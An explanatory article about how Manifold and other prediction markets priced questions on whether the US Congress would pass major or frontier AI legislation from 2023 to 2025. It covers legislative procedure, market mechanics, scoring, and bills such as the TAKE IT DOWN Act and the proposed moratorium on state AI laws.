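# Manifold markets on whether Congress would pass AI legislation, 2023–2025

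## What Congress did on AI from 2023 to 2025, and how a Manifold market works

Manifold is a prediction market, a website where people use a play currency called mana (Ṁ) to trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Traders read a share's price as a probability, so a YES share at 20% means about a one-in-five chance. From 2023 to 2025, some traders bet on whether the US Congress would pass a major or comprehensive law on artificial intelligence by a set date, or a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Most of these questions ended in NO. Whether the prices were too high depends partly on how likely a law looked at the time and partly on what a Manifold price measures.

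### Schumer's promise and the 118th Congress

On June 21, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, said in a speech at a Washington think tank that he was working on "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan AI legislation. His outline, the SAFE Innovation framework (short for security, accountability, foundations and explainability), had goals but no bill text. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) lists the goals as protecting elections from AI-generated misinformation, shielding workers and intellectual property, preventing exploitation by algorithms, and setting guardrails against bad actors, while promoting American innovation.

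A trader that summer could have argued for either YES or NO. Senate leaders usually leave drafting to individual senators or committees, but Schumer, who controlled the floor schedule, had taken it on himself, with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. However, Jalonick noted that the effort was "in its earliest stages", and Schumer admitted that "in many ways, we're starting from scratch." The Republicans who ran the House had set no ambitious goals of their own.

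Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests at the nine closed AI Insight Forums that the senators held from September 13 to December 6. The first forum brought in technology executives such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Later ones covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" and national security. Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government than he found. Schumer closed the last forum by promising "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation to tackle AI", though he warned that perhaps no law could cover every issue.

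In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, a report with recommendations for the committees that would write the bills. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that it emphasized new funding and offered little on guardrails. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had objected to the closed meetings as early as June 2023. They write that bills on deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk systems, and personal data then failed to pass despite support in both parties.

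Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from the talks. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blamed the secrecy, since it gave the press and the public little chance to learn why a law might matter. Their claim is hard to test, and Mike Capps, a technology executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the closed doors had kept the discussion focused. Lack of time may explain the failure as much as either. Nearly eleven months of the two-year Congress passed between the framework and the roadmap. After the roadmap, less than eight months remained for drafting and votes, and a presidential election fell in that period. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law or a frontier-AI law.

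### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Most bills never leave committee. A committee that takes an interest may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send the bill to the full chamber. In the House, a simple majority can then pass it.

The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a minority of senators can hold a bill up. Neither party has held 60 seats in recent years, so an ordinary bill needs support from both. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, and supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to use that exemption in 2025. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. If a bill isn't finished when the two-year Congress ends,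 it lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A bill's chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each of these stages. To use invented figures, suppose a bill has a 60% chance of clearing its committees, then 60% in the House, 60% in the Senate and 60% at the president's desk, each assuming it passed the stage before. Its chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. A bill can therefore be likely to pass each stage but unlikely to become law.

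Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated on August 3, lists AI bills stalled at several of these points. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, had moved past introduction. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue, passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not received a House vote. The KIDS Act, a package that includes rules on chatbots and minors, passed the House in June but had not passed the Senate.

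Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy for the coming year, every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A member whose own bill would never get floor time can try to attach its text to the NDAA, even if it has little to do with defense. According to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), the bill for fiscal year 2026, which the Senate had approved 77–20 that October, included language on survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a program to coordinate federal AI research, also became law as part of a defense bill, in January 2021.

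Leaders of both parties and the chairs of the relevant committees can each keep a provision out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so the provisions that survive tend to be narrow. The NDAA is therefore a plausible vehicle for an AI provision but a much less plausible one for a comprehensive AI law.

### Federal AI law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive AI statute and no statute on frontier AI. In August, Steptoe's tracker listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers non-consensual intimate images. The firm describes the tracker as a selection, so other laws may contain smaller AI provisions that it omits.

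Members of Congress have made many proposals on AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By September, after a series of grim warnings from AI companies' leaders, members were discussing AI with new urgency, but most were about to leave Washington until after the November election. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found the House leaders split over whether regulating AI was Congress's job. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted the labs to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act at once. President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront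 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs looked possible before the election.

The Democrats then won both chambers, and they take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer to lead the new Senate majority, and AI has become an issue in the contest. In a letter of November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a day-one plan (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen responded by proposing mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and developer liability. A spokesperson for Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen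 unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*), a phrase Schumer had used at the last Insight Forum three years earlier. Schumer would have more Democratic votes than before, but according to Hickenlooper's letter the new majority will have at most 56 seats, at least four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump will still be able to veto bills.

The closest thing to a new AI law is again in the defense bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that congressional leaders moved in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval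 the three measures needed to join the final package. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, expected the text within days. One of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. That would matter a great deal to the industry, but it would place no safety duties on model developers. Whether it would count as "major AI legislation" on Manifold depends on how the question's writer defines the term.

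### How a Manifold market works

Any user can open a market. The creator writes a question with a deadline, such as whether Congress will pass a given kind of law before January 1 of a given year, and adds resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as YES. The creator also puts up some mana to fund trading.

That mana goes to an automated market maker, a formula that always stands ready to sell YES or NO shares, so a trader never has to wait for a partner. In its simplest form the market maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares and obeys two rules:

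- the price of YES is n / (y + n);
- a trade must leave the product y × n unchanged.

Manifold uses a weighted version, which lets a market open at a price other than 50% even when the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares. The unweighted version is enough to show what a bet does.

For example, the creator puts in Ṁ100. One mana buys one YES share and one NO share, because exactly one of the two will pay Ṁ1 in the end. The pool therefore starts with 100 of each, the price is 50%, and the product of the two share counts is 10,000. The first trader thinks the law is unlikely and bets Ṁ100 on NO. The market maker converts the Ṁ100 into 100 new pairs, which brings the pool to 200 of each, and gives the trader NO shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader receives 150 NO shares, leaving 200 YES and 50 NO in the pool. The price is now 50 / 250, or 20%.

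Now a hopeful second trader bets Ṁ50 on YES. The pool grows to 250 YES and 100 NO, the trader receives 150 YES shares, and 100 of each remain. The price is back at 50%. One bet of Ṁ50 has moved the "probability" of a federal law by 30 points. The same bet does far less in a deeper pool (fees left out):

| Pool before the bet | Price before | Price after Ṁ50 on YES | YES shares received |
|---|---|---|---|
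| 200 YES, 50 NO | 20% | 50% | 150 |
| 2,000 YES, 500 NO | 20% | 23.2% | 232 |
| 20,000 YES, 5,000 NO | 20% | 20.3% | 248 |

When a price is badly off, other users have a reason to bet it back down. Manifold's *Calibration*, the company's page on its own track record, relies on this argument. But the correction happens only if somebody notices the error, and on a question with a distant deadline the reward may be years away. Manifold's data showed no further gain in accuracy once a market had about 10 to 20 traders, but the company had not yet analyzed the effect of liquidity, the depth of the pool in the table above. A price from a thin market may therefore reflect little more than the opinion of the last person to bet.

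A market ends when its creator resolves it to YES, NO or N/A (which cancels the question), though a moderator can step in if the creator is absent or resolves it incorrectly. If it resolves to YES, each YES share pays Ṁ1 and each NO share pays nothing, so the second trader above would collect Ṁ150 for a stake of Ṁ50. Since the creator usually judges the outcome, traders on a loosely worded question are betting partly on what Congress does and partly on how one person interprets "major" or "comprehensive". Two creators could disagree, for example, about whether a chip rule in a defense bill qualifies.

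### Too high, or too sure?

Calibration is how closely market prices match the frequency of outcomes. In Manifold's example, if a group of markets at 70% is well calibrated, 70% of them should resolve YES. A single market is not enough to test calibration. An event fairly priced at 41% fails to happen 59 times in 100, so one NO is weak evidence that the price was wrong.

The Brier score puts a number on forecasts by averaging the squared gap between each forecast f and its outcome o, where o is 1 for YES and 0 for NO:

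Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25. If an event does not happen, a price of 41% scores 0.41², or 0.168, and a price of 5% scores 0.0025. Manifold reports a score of 0.17423 for its markets overall, so 0.168 is ordinary for the site.

Brier scores can mislead when the event is rare. If 5% of a large set of questions on AI laws resolve YES, someone who prices them all at 5% scores 0.0475. Someone who prices them all at 20%, four times too high, scores 0.07, which still looks excellent compared with Manifold's average. Finding out whether prices ran high requires comparing them directly with the outcomes and with the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened before.

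People who call the markets "overconfident about Congress" usually mean that traders overestimate the chance of YES, so that prices are higher than the rate at which YES occurs. In the technical sense, overconfidence means that prices are too close to 0% or 100%. Traders who put a law at 97% when such laws pass 70% of the time are overconfident, and so are traders who put it at 1% when the true rate is 10%. A price of 41% may well be too high, but it is far from either extreme. If many AI-law questions stood at 41% and only one in twenty resolved YES, the traders would have badly overestimated the chance of YES, but they would have been underconfident in the technical sense, because they should have been surer of NO.

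## The questions on major and frontier AI laws, with their prices and outcomes

### The bet between Samuel Hammond and Ezra Brodey

On August 11, 2023, seven weeks after Schumer's speech, Samuel Hammond bet Ezra Brodey real money that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" and the president would sign it by January 10, 2025. Brodey would pay Hammond $400 if that happened, and Hammond would pay Brodey $800 if it didn't. Hammond announced the terms in *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), a blog post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The deadline fell ten days into the new year to give the president time to sign a bill from the usual December rush.

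Those are steep odds to accept. If p is the chance of such a law, Hammond's expected gain in dollars was

400p − 800(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 2/3. Taking the bet was therefore like buying YES shares at 67%. But Hammond opened the post by writing that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms" and was only higher than most people would guess. Someone who put the chance at 30% would expect to lose $440. Perhaps Hammond was willing to pay for the attention that a public bet brings. Or the modest estimate may have referred to major legislation as most readers would understand it, while the contract covered a great deal more.

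Brodey's matching market, Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, lists 20 kinds of provision under seven headings, from privacy to training runs. A law containing any one of them was enough for YES. Some would be major by most people's standards, such as an amendment excluding AI outputs from Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. Others are modest, such as a duty to notify people promptly when a breach exposes their personal data in an AI system, or guidelines on how developers may collect training data. Hammond pointed out that the law did not have to be comprehensive, or even good. The event described in the criteria was therefore more likely than the one in the title.

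By January 8, 2025, two days before the deadline, YES was trading at 3% on Manifold. The 118th Congress had ended on January 3, so any new bill would have had to pass in the first week of the 119th. Traders could also review everything the 118th had passed, including its last defense bill, and at 3%, few can have thought that any of it met even one of the 20 criteria.

### Hammond's arguments and what happened

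Hammond granted that the case for NO was simple. Congress usually does nothing, especially without time to build a consensus. It still had to finish the defense bill and reauthorize the Federal Aviation Administration, and 2024 was an election year.

Hammond's reply relied mainly on a comparison with March 2020, when Congress drafted and passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion relief package, within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. A few months earlier, hardly anyone in Washington had been thinking about Covid. Hammond thought public awareness of AI in August 2023 was about where awareness of Covid had been in late February or early March 2020. He expected a shock within 12 to 18 months that would do for AI what the actor Tom Hanks's infection had done for Covid. He named no single trigger, but predicted that by the next summer there would be GPT-5-level models,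 more reliable AI agents and "an explosion in deepfakes, scams, and cyberattacks".

No shock of that size reached Congress before the bet expired. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months too late. The senators' roadmap of May 2024 called for $32 billion a year in non-defense AI research, but the law firm Mintz, in its newsletter *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), still considered comprehensive AI legislation unlikely in that Congress.

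The CARES Act is good evidence that Congress can move fast after a crisis. But the bet also required a crisis within 17 months, and the precedent doesn't help estimate the chance of that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law had an 80% chance of passing after a crisis and a 10% chance without one. The chance of a crisis would have to be 81% for the law's overall chance to reach 67%. The CARES Act also mostly handed out money, which Congress may find easier to agree on than new duties for an industry.

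Hammond argued more generally that base rates mislead in Congress because policy changes in bursts. The distribution of policy change has fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve would suggest. "No change" can then be the best single guess while people still underrate the chance of a large change. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling, since few people will prepare a bill that everyone assumes will fail. This is a reasonable argument for buying at 15% when everyone else says 5%, but it doesn't justify 67%. The outcome doesn't refute the argument, because policy that changes in rare bursts will usually go 17 months without one.

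Hammond was half right about the election year. The post noted that 2020, also an election year, was one of Congress's most productive in modern history. Congress passed laws in 2024 too, but AI regulation was not among them. Manifold's *[Mega Market] What will the US Congress do in 2024?* resolved YES on more than 50 laws, on aid to Ukraine and on aid to Israel.

Hammond also expected members to want protection against deepfakes and robocalls well before November 5. In March 2024, senators introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, but in September Steptoe still listed it only as having "possible movement". Congress was "unable to pass real AI legislation" that year, as GZERO Media put it, but California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes.

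The post suggested that Democrats, who seemed likely to lose the Senate and did, would hurry to legislate before Republicans took over. Two weeks after the election, Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024) was still urging Congress to pass a bipartisan bill to put a national AI research resource into law. Congress did not pass it, and the bill probably wouldn't have won Hammond the bet anyway, since it offered resources to researchers and placed no duties on developers.

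Hammond's choice of bill was better. The post cited the annual defense bill, the NDAA, whose Senate version that July mentioned artificial intelligence 131 times. Some AI provisions did become law through the NDAA, but they were small. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, the NDAA for 2024 did not make companies watermark AI-generated content so that people could identify it later, but required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to hold a prize competition for ways to do so.

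Hammond also argued that Europe's AI Act, then due around April 2024, might push Congress to move on a similar schedule. The European Union adopted its law in 2024, but Congress did not follow.

### The other questions

Few questions of this kind had deadlines as early as 2023. One that did, *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022), was on Metaculus, another forecasting site. It would have resolved Yes if even one member had introduced a bill before January 1, 2024 to limit the use of large language models. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No.

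Three Manifold users wrote questions that together cover much of what people then meant by regulating frontier AI. Barnett opened *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. For a YES resolution, the government had to define a large training run by a specific threshold, then either require permits for such runs or penalize developers who failed to meet safety or governance requirements.

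Ball's question, *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI*, required an agency with its own full-time staff and the authority to regulate AI generally, so an advisory board would not count. Despite its broad title, Vollmer's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* required a law or executive order meant to ban frontier companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities. A user asked whether "frontier companies" meant only the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) or any company at the leading edge, and was told that either would count.

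Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* was copied from Metaculus and included California because most frontier labs have their headquarters there. In Washington on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licenses. Another market, *Will the US government require AI labs to run safety/alignment evals*, covered tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities and meets safety standards. A small market with several dates, *When will a national law be in force in the US*, required a national law that could in principle stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

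In the table, "NO" means that the market resolved NO. "Did not happen" means that the event failed to occur by the deadline.

| Question | Deadline | Traders and volume | Price of YES | What counted besides an act of Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on large training runs (Barnett) | End of 2024 | 80; Ṁ22,000 | – | Executive orders, agency rules | NO |
| New federal agency for AI (Ball) | End of 2024 | 28; Ṁ9,400 | – | Executive action | NO |
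| Ban on publishing dangerous models (Vollmer) | End of 2025 | 35; Ṁ3,400 | 41% in January 2025; 15% by mid-December | Executive orders | NO |
| License to train large models | End of 2025 | 20; Ṁ801 | 22% in January 2025; 2% by mid-December | California law | Did not happen |
| Legislation that substantially slows US AI progress | End of 2025 | – | 18% around January 2025; 7% by mid-December | Nothing | Did not happen |
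| Mandatory safety evaluations | End of 2025 | 48; Ṁ5,169 | 20% around January 2025; 6% by mid-December | Any federal legal requirement | Did not happen |
| National safety law in force | End of 2024 | 4; Ṁ121 | – | Lasting executive orders | NO |
| National safety law in force | End of 2025 | 4; Ṁ121 | 34% | Lasting executive orders | Did not happen |

In the comments on the two most-traded questions, one trader put the probability for Barnett's at "15-20%". On Ball's, another thought the Department of Homeland Security might have been the last such agency, created during a rare moment of national unity, and called the price far too high even compared with the base rate.

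Vollmer's 41% for a ban on publishing dangerous models seems inconsistent with Manifold's 20% for mandatory evaluations at about the same time. Such a ban would be difficult to enforce without testing models for danger, so it should seldom be much more likely than a testing requirement. Some traders may have bet based on the question's title, "regulate AI development", rather than its stricter text.

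The national safety law market is the clearest example of a price based on very little trading. The price for a law by the end of 2025 was still 34% that December, with the same four traders and the same Ṁ121 of volume. The market's other prices contradict each other. A law in force before January 1, 2029 is also in force before January 1, 2030, but traders had the earlier date at 69% and the later one at 66%. Anyone could have made a small profit by buying NO on the earlier date and YES on the later one, but nobody had done so.

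Questions with longer deadlines had much higher prices. In January 2025, *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 50% for 2028, more than double the price for a federal or Californian license by the end of 2025. In December, the price for mandatory evaluations in 2025 was down to 6%, while *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* put a similar policy by 2028 at 82%, though only six people had traded on it. In April 2026, after the NO resolutions of 2025, Manifold traders still gave a federal AI law a 25% chance before the end of the year, and the price for a license by 2028 had fallen only to 44%.

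### Executive orders and state laws

Of the questions in the table, only the one on slowing AI progress required legislation, so the prices of the others did not measure confidence in Congress alone. Ball's question originally mentioned only legislation, but when a user pointed out that presidents and their officials have created agencies without Congress, Ball replied that such an agency would count too. A 41% price on Vollmer's question combined the chance of a law with the chance of a presidential order, and traders may have thought the order more likely.

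President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was relevant to several of the questions. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* says the order required developers of certain AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Its threshold was 10^26 computing operations, which one Manifold trader estimated at about five times the training compute of GPT-4. Barnett's question called for a numerical definition of this kind, but developers above the threshold had only to report to the government, not get its permission, and the market resolved NO.

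The order caused more argument on the evaluations question. A trader who held YES shares wrote that the question should resolve YES once the National Institute of Standards and Technology developed its guidance on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Another replied that a company could apparently comply by reporting that it had done no evaluations. The YES holder conceded that the order did not seem to require evaluations yet.

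The order did not ban the release of dangerous models either, so Vollmer's question stayed open. Under the criteria of the national safety law market, mere reporting did not count, and an executive order would count only if a new president from the other party left it in place for 100 days. Biden's order would have failed that condition too. On a Lawfare podcast looking back at 2025, host Kevin Frazier mentioned the rescission of Biden's AI orders among that year's events. After the rescission, an executive order could produce a YES in the end-2025 markets only if President Trump issued a new one.

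California went further than Congress in legislating on frontier AI. Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024 but signed another in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Good Judgment Open, *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court*, 2025). The act did not create a license for training, and by late October forecasters on Metaculus put the original licensing question at 0.1%.

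Around January 2025, Manifold had "Will AI get regulated after the US president election until the end of 2025?" at 70%. This high price can't be scored fairly because the title mentions neither Congress nor any minimum level of regulation. A creator who read the question loosely could have resolved it YES after a state law, an executive order or a narrow federal law such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so 70% may have been reasonable.

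### What three NOs can show

Three of the January 2025 prices can serve as a worked example: 41% for Vollmer's ban, 22% for a license and 18% for legislation that substantially slows AI progress. None of the three events happened. Vollmer's market resolved NO. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had the same deadline and also ended without such a law, which rules out both the slowdown legislation and a federal license. California's new law does not require a license either.

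With every outcome at 0, the Brier score is the average of the squared prices:

(0.41² + 0.22² + 0.18²) / 3 = (0.168 + 0.048 + 0.032) / 3 = 0.083

A forecaster who had put all three at 5% would have scored 0.0025. The score depends a good deal on the date of the prices. Manifold's mid-December prices for the same questions, 15%, 2% and 7%, scored 0.009, but only about two weeks remained before the deadline.

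The gap between 0.083 and 0.0025 makes the January prices look bad. However, the low forecast wins whenever the answer is NO, whether or not it was the better estimate. A fairer test is how surprising three NOs would have been if the prices were right. Treating the events as independent, the chance of three NOs was

0.59 × 0.78 × 0.82 = 0.38, or 38%.

If each event really had a 5% chance, the probability of three NOs was 0.95³, or 86%. Three NOs are therefore about 2.3 times as likely under the low estimate as under Manifold's prices. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should end up about 69% confident in the low one, which is a real but small shift for a year of waiting.

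The events were not independent, though. The kind of shock Hammond expected would have made a ban, a license and a slowdown all more likely, and a president and Congress opposed to regulation made all three less likely. In the extreme case, a license or a slowdown could only have happened alongside Vollmer's ban. The chance of three NOs would then have been the chance of no ban, which was 59% at Manifold's price and 95% at the low estimate. The ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.6, and the undecided person would end up at 62%.

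Much stronger evidence that the prices were too high would require a far longer run of NOs. A NO is only about 1.19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.80) if the true chance of YES is 5% as it is if the chance is 20%, the market price. It takes 18 independent NOs in a row to bring that factor to 20. Eighteen questions about the same Congress in the same year would be much weaker evidence, since one political shift in Washington could have turned many of them to YES together.

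## How the markets priced two real bills in 2025

In 2025 traders could bet on two bills that were more specific than "major AI legislation". Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously. In May the House passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act, and Melania Trump later backed it (Ortutay 2025, *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’*). The Senate passed it unanimously. Congress gave it final approval on April 28, 2025, according to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Members had introduced more than 150 AI-related bills in the previous Congress, but according to Brookings'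 *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, none had this much support.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Online platforms must also take such images down within 48 hours of a request, as ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025) explains. Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025) notes that platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced that duty since May 19, 2026, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

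In *President Signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Etienne called the Act "the first major law governing harms from generative AI". Etienne was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, but the description is defensible. However, the Act imposes its duties on the people who publish images and the platforms that host them. It does not require companies that train image generators to get a license or run a safety test, and it does not limit the size of their models or the data they train on.

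### The deepfake answers on Manifold

A Manifold user called SaviorofPlant asked *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, with a deadline of January 3, 2027 and several answers that traded separately. In a snapshot stored in April 2025, "Restrictions on pornographic deepfakes" stood at 75%, restrictions on deepfakes of real people at 77%, and limits on models above a certain size or amount of compute at 13%. The deepfake answers had also led earlier, when traders had bet only Ṁ598 on the question and the three answers stood at 66%, 71% and 26%.

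SaviorofPlant's rules required a regulation to be in the text of a bill that passed both chambers and survived any veto. On a plain reading, the TAKE IT DOWN Act met that test for both deepfake answers, so a price of 75% was, if anything, too low. The Act restricts the publication of pornographic deepfakes and applies to images of real people.

But neither answer had resolved in the latest snapshot of the question, from October 30, 2025, and both were at 43% on total volume of Ṁ1,953. The prices may be older than the snapshot, so they don't prove that traders ignored the signing. If they postdate the signing, anyone confident of a YES resolution could have more than doubled a small bet. Perhaps few of the question's 21 traders were still watching, or they doubted that SaviorofPlant would ever resolve it. In either case, 43% would be a poor measure of whether Congress would restrict deepfakes,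 because Congress had already done so.

### One Act, different answers

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade event contracts for dollars, had a contract with a looser title, *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* According to its summary, the contract would pay out if a bill "regulating AI", for example by limiting how AI could be used, became law by the end of 2025. A YES contract cost 45¢ in a snapshot stored on May 5, after Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but before Trump signed it.

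A trader who read only the summary could reasonably have thought the Act would count, since it forbids one use of AI images. The full terms, in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, were much narrower. To qualify, a law had to ban the creation of products that use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), limit their training, prevent certain uses of them, or restrict trade in them with foreigners.

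The 45¢ price may have had as much to do with the wording as with Congress. Trump's signature was close to certain by then. Let q be the chance that Kalshi would count the Act, and r the chance that some other qualifying law would pass by December. A fair price would be

q + (1 − q) × r.

Assuming r was 10%, a price of 45% implies that q was about 39%. In that case, most of the price reflected the chance that a bill Congress had already passed would qualify.

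Kalshi did not count the Act. Robinhood, a brokerage that also offered the contract, explained in *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* that the Act covers publishing digital forgeries, not creating, training, using or exporting large language models. A ban on using large language models to make the forgeries would have been enough for YES. The contract stayed open, and its price was down to 1¢ in a snapshot saved that December.

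Polymarket, another prediction market, asked whether the United States would enact an "AI safety bill" in 2025. According to the rules shown by Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, a law could qualify by forbidding the release of specific AI systems, restricting training, preventing certain uses, or requiring human oversight. The clause on uses could be argued to cover the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but YES traded at 0.1¢ near the deadline. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records a NO resolution and $128,900 of lifetime trading.

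The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoided the problem by stating in advance, in its question's background text, that the TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed the publication of AI-generated content and did not directly regulate AI systems or their development. Without that note, the Act might have started the same argument, because the criteria called for binding requirements that specifically targeted AI, and a "prohibited use" could count as one. Forecasters finished at 1%, and the question resolved NO, as Vollmer's did on Manifold.

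A reader who counts the TAKE IT DOWN Act as AI regulation could therefore say that Congress regulated AI in 2025, even though all these stricter questions correctly resolved NO. Adding up the NOs across platforms would understate what Congress did, and a YES on a loose question would be almost no evidence about the chance of a law on frontier models.

### The moratorium and the Byrd Rule

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* estimated that it would override existing laws in five states and more than 1,000 pending bills. The House passed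 the budget bill on May 22, 2025, by one vote.

The bill was going through reconciliation, the budget procedure that is exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision in such a bill must change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, checks the text beforehand. Any senator can still object on the floor to a provision that breaks the rule, and keeping it then normally takes 60 votes.

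Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, thought the House text would fail. The text's link to the budget was $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems, which hardly required a ban on state AI laws. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase in a budget bill, even though the increase would have greatly affected spending and revenue. Republicans could have overruled the parliamentarian by a simple majority, but Majority Leader John Thune had called doing so on other issues "totally akin to killing the filibuster", the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate.

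RobertM (2025), in *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment*, expected the parliamentarian's review to remove the moratorium before it reached the floor. RobertM counted about 85 Byrd Rule objections since 1985, of which the Senate had upheld 73, or 86%. Only one provision had survived an objection since 2000.

Some Manifold traders made the same argument. Austin's Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, drew 61 traders and Ṁ120,000 in volume. One trader bought Ṁ400 of NO and wrote that YES buyers didn't appreciate what bypassing the Byrd Rule would mean. This trader thought the question was really whether the Senate would "effectively end the filibuster". Another thought Republicans were more likely to win over enough Democrats than to do that, but considered both unlikely.

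### Cruz's rewrite

The Byrd Rule argument was strong against the House text, but senators could change it. According to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Cruz and other Senate Republicans released a new version on June 5. It made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's technology blog, put the existing broadband program at $42.45 billion and the proposed addition at $500 million.

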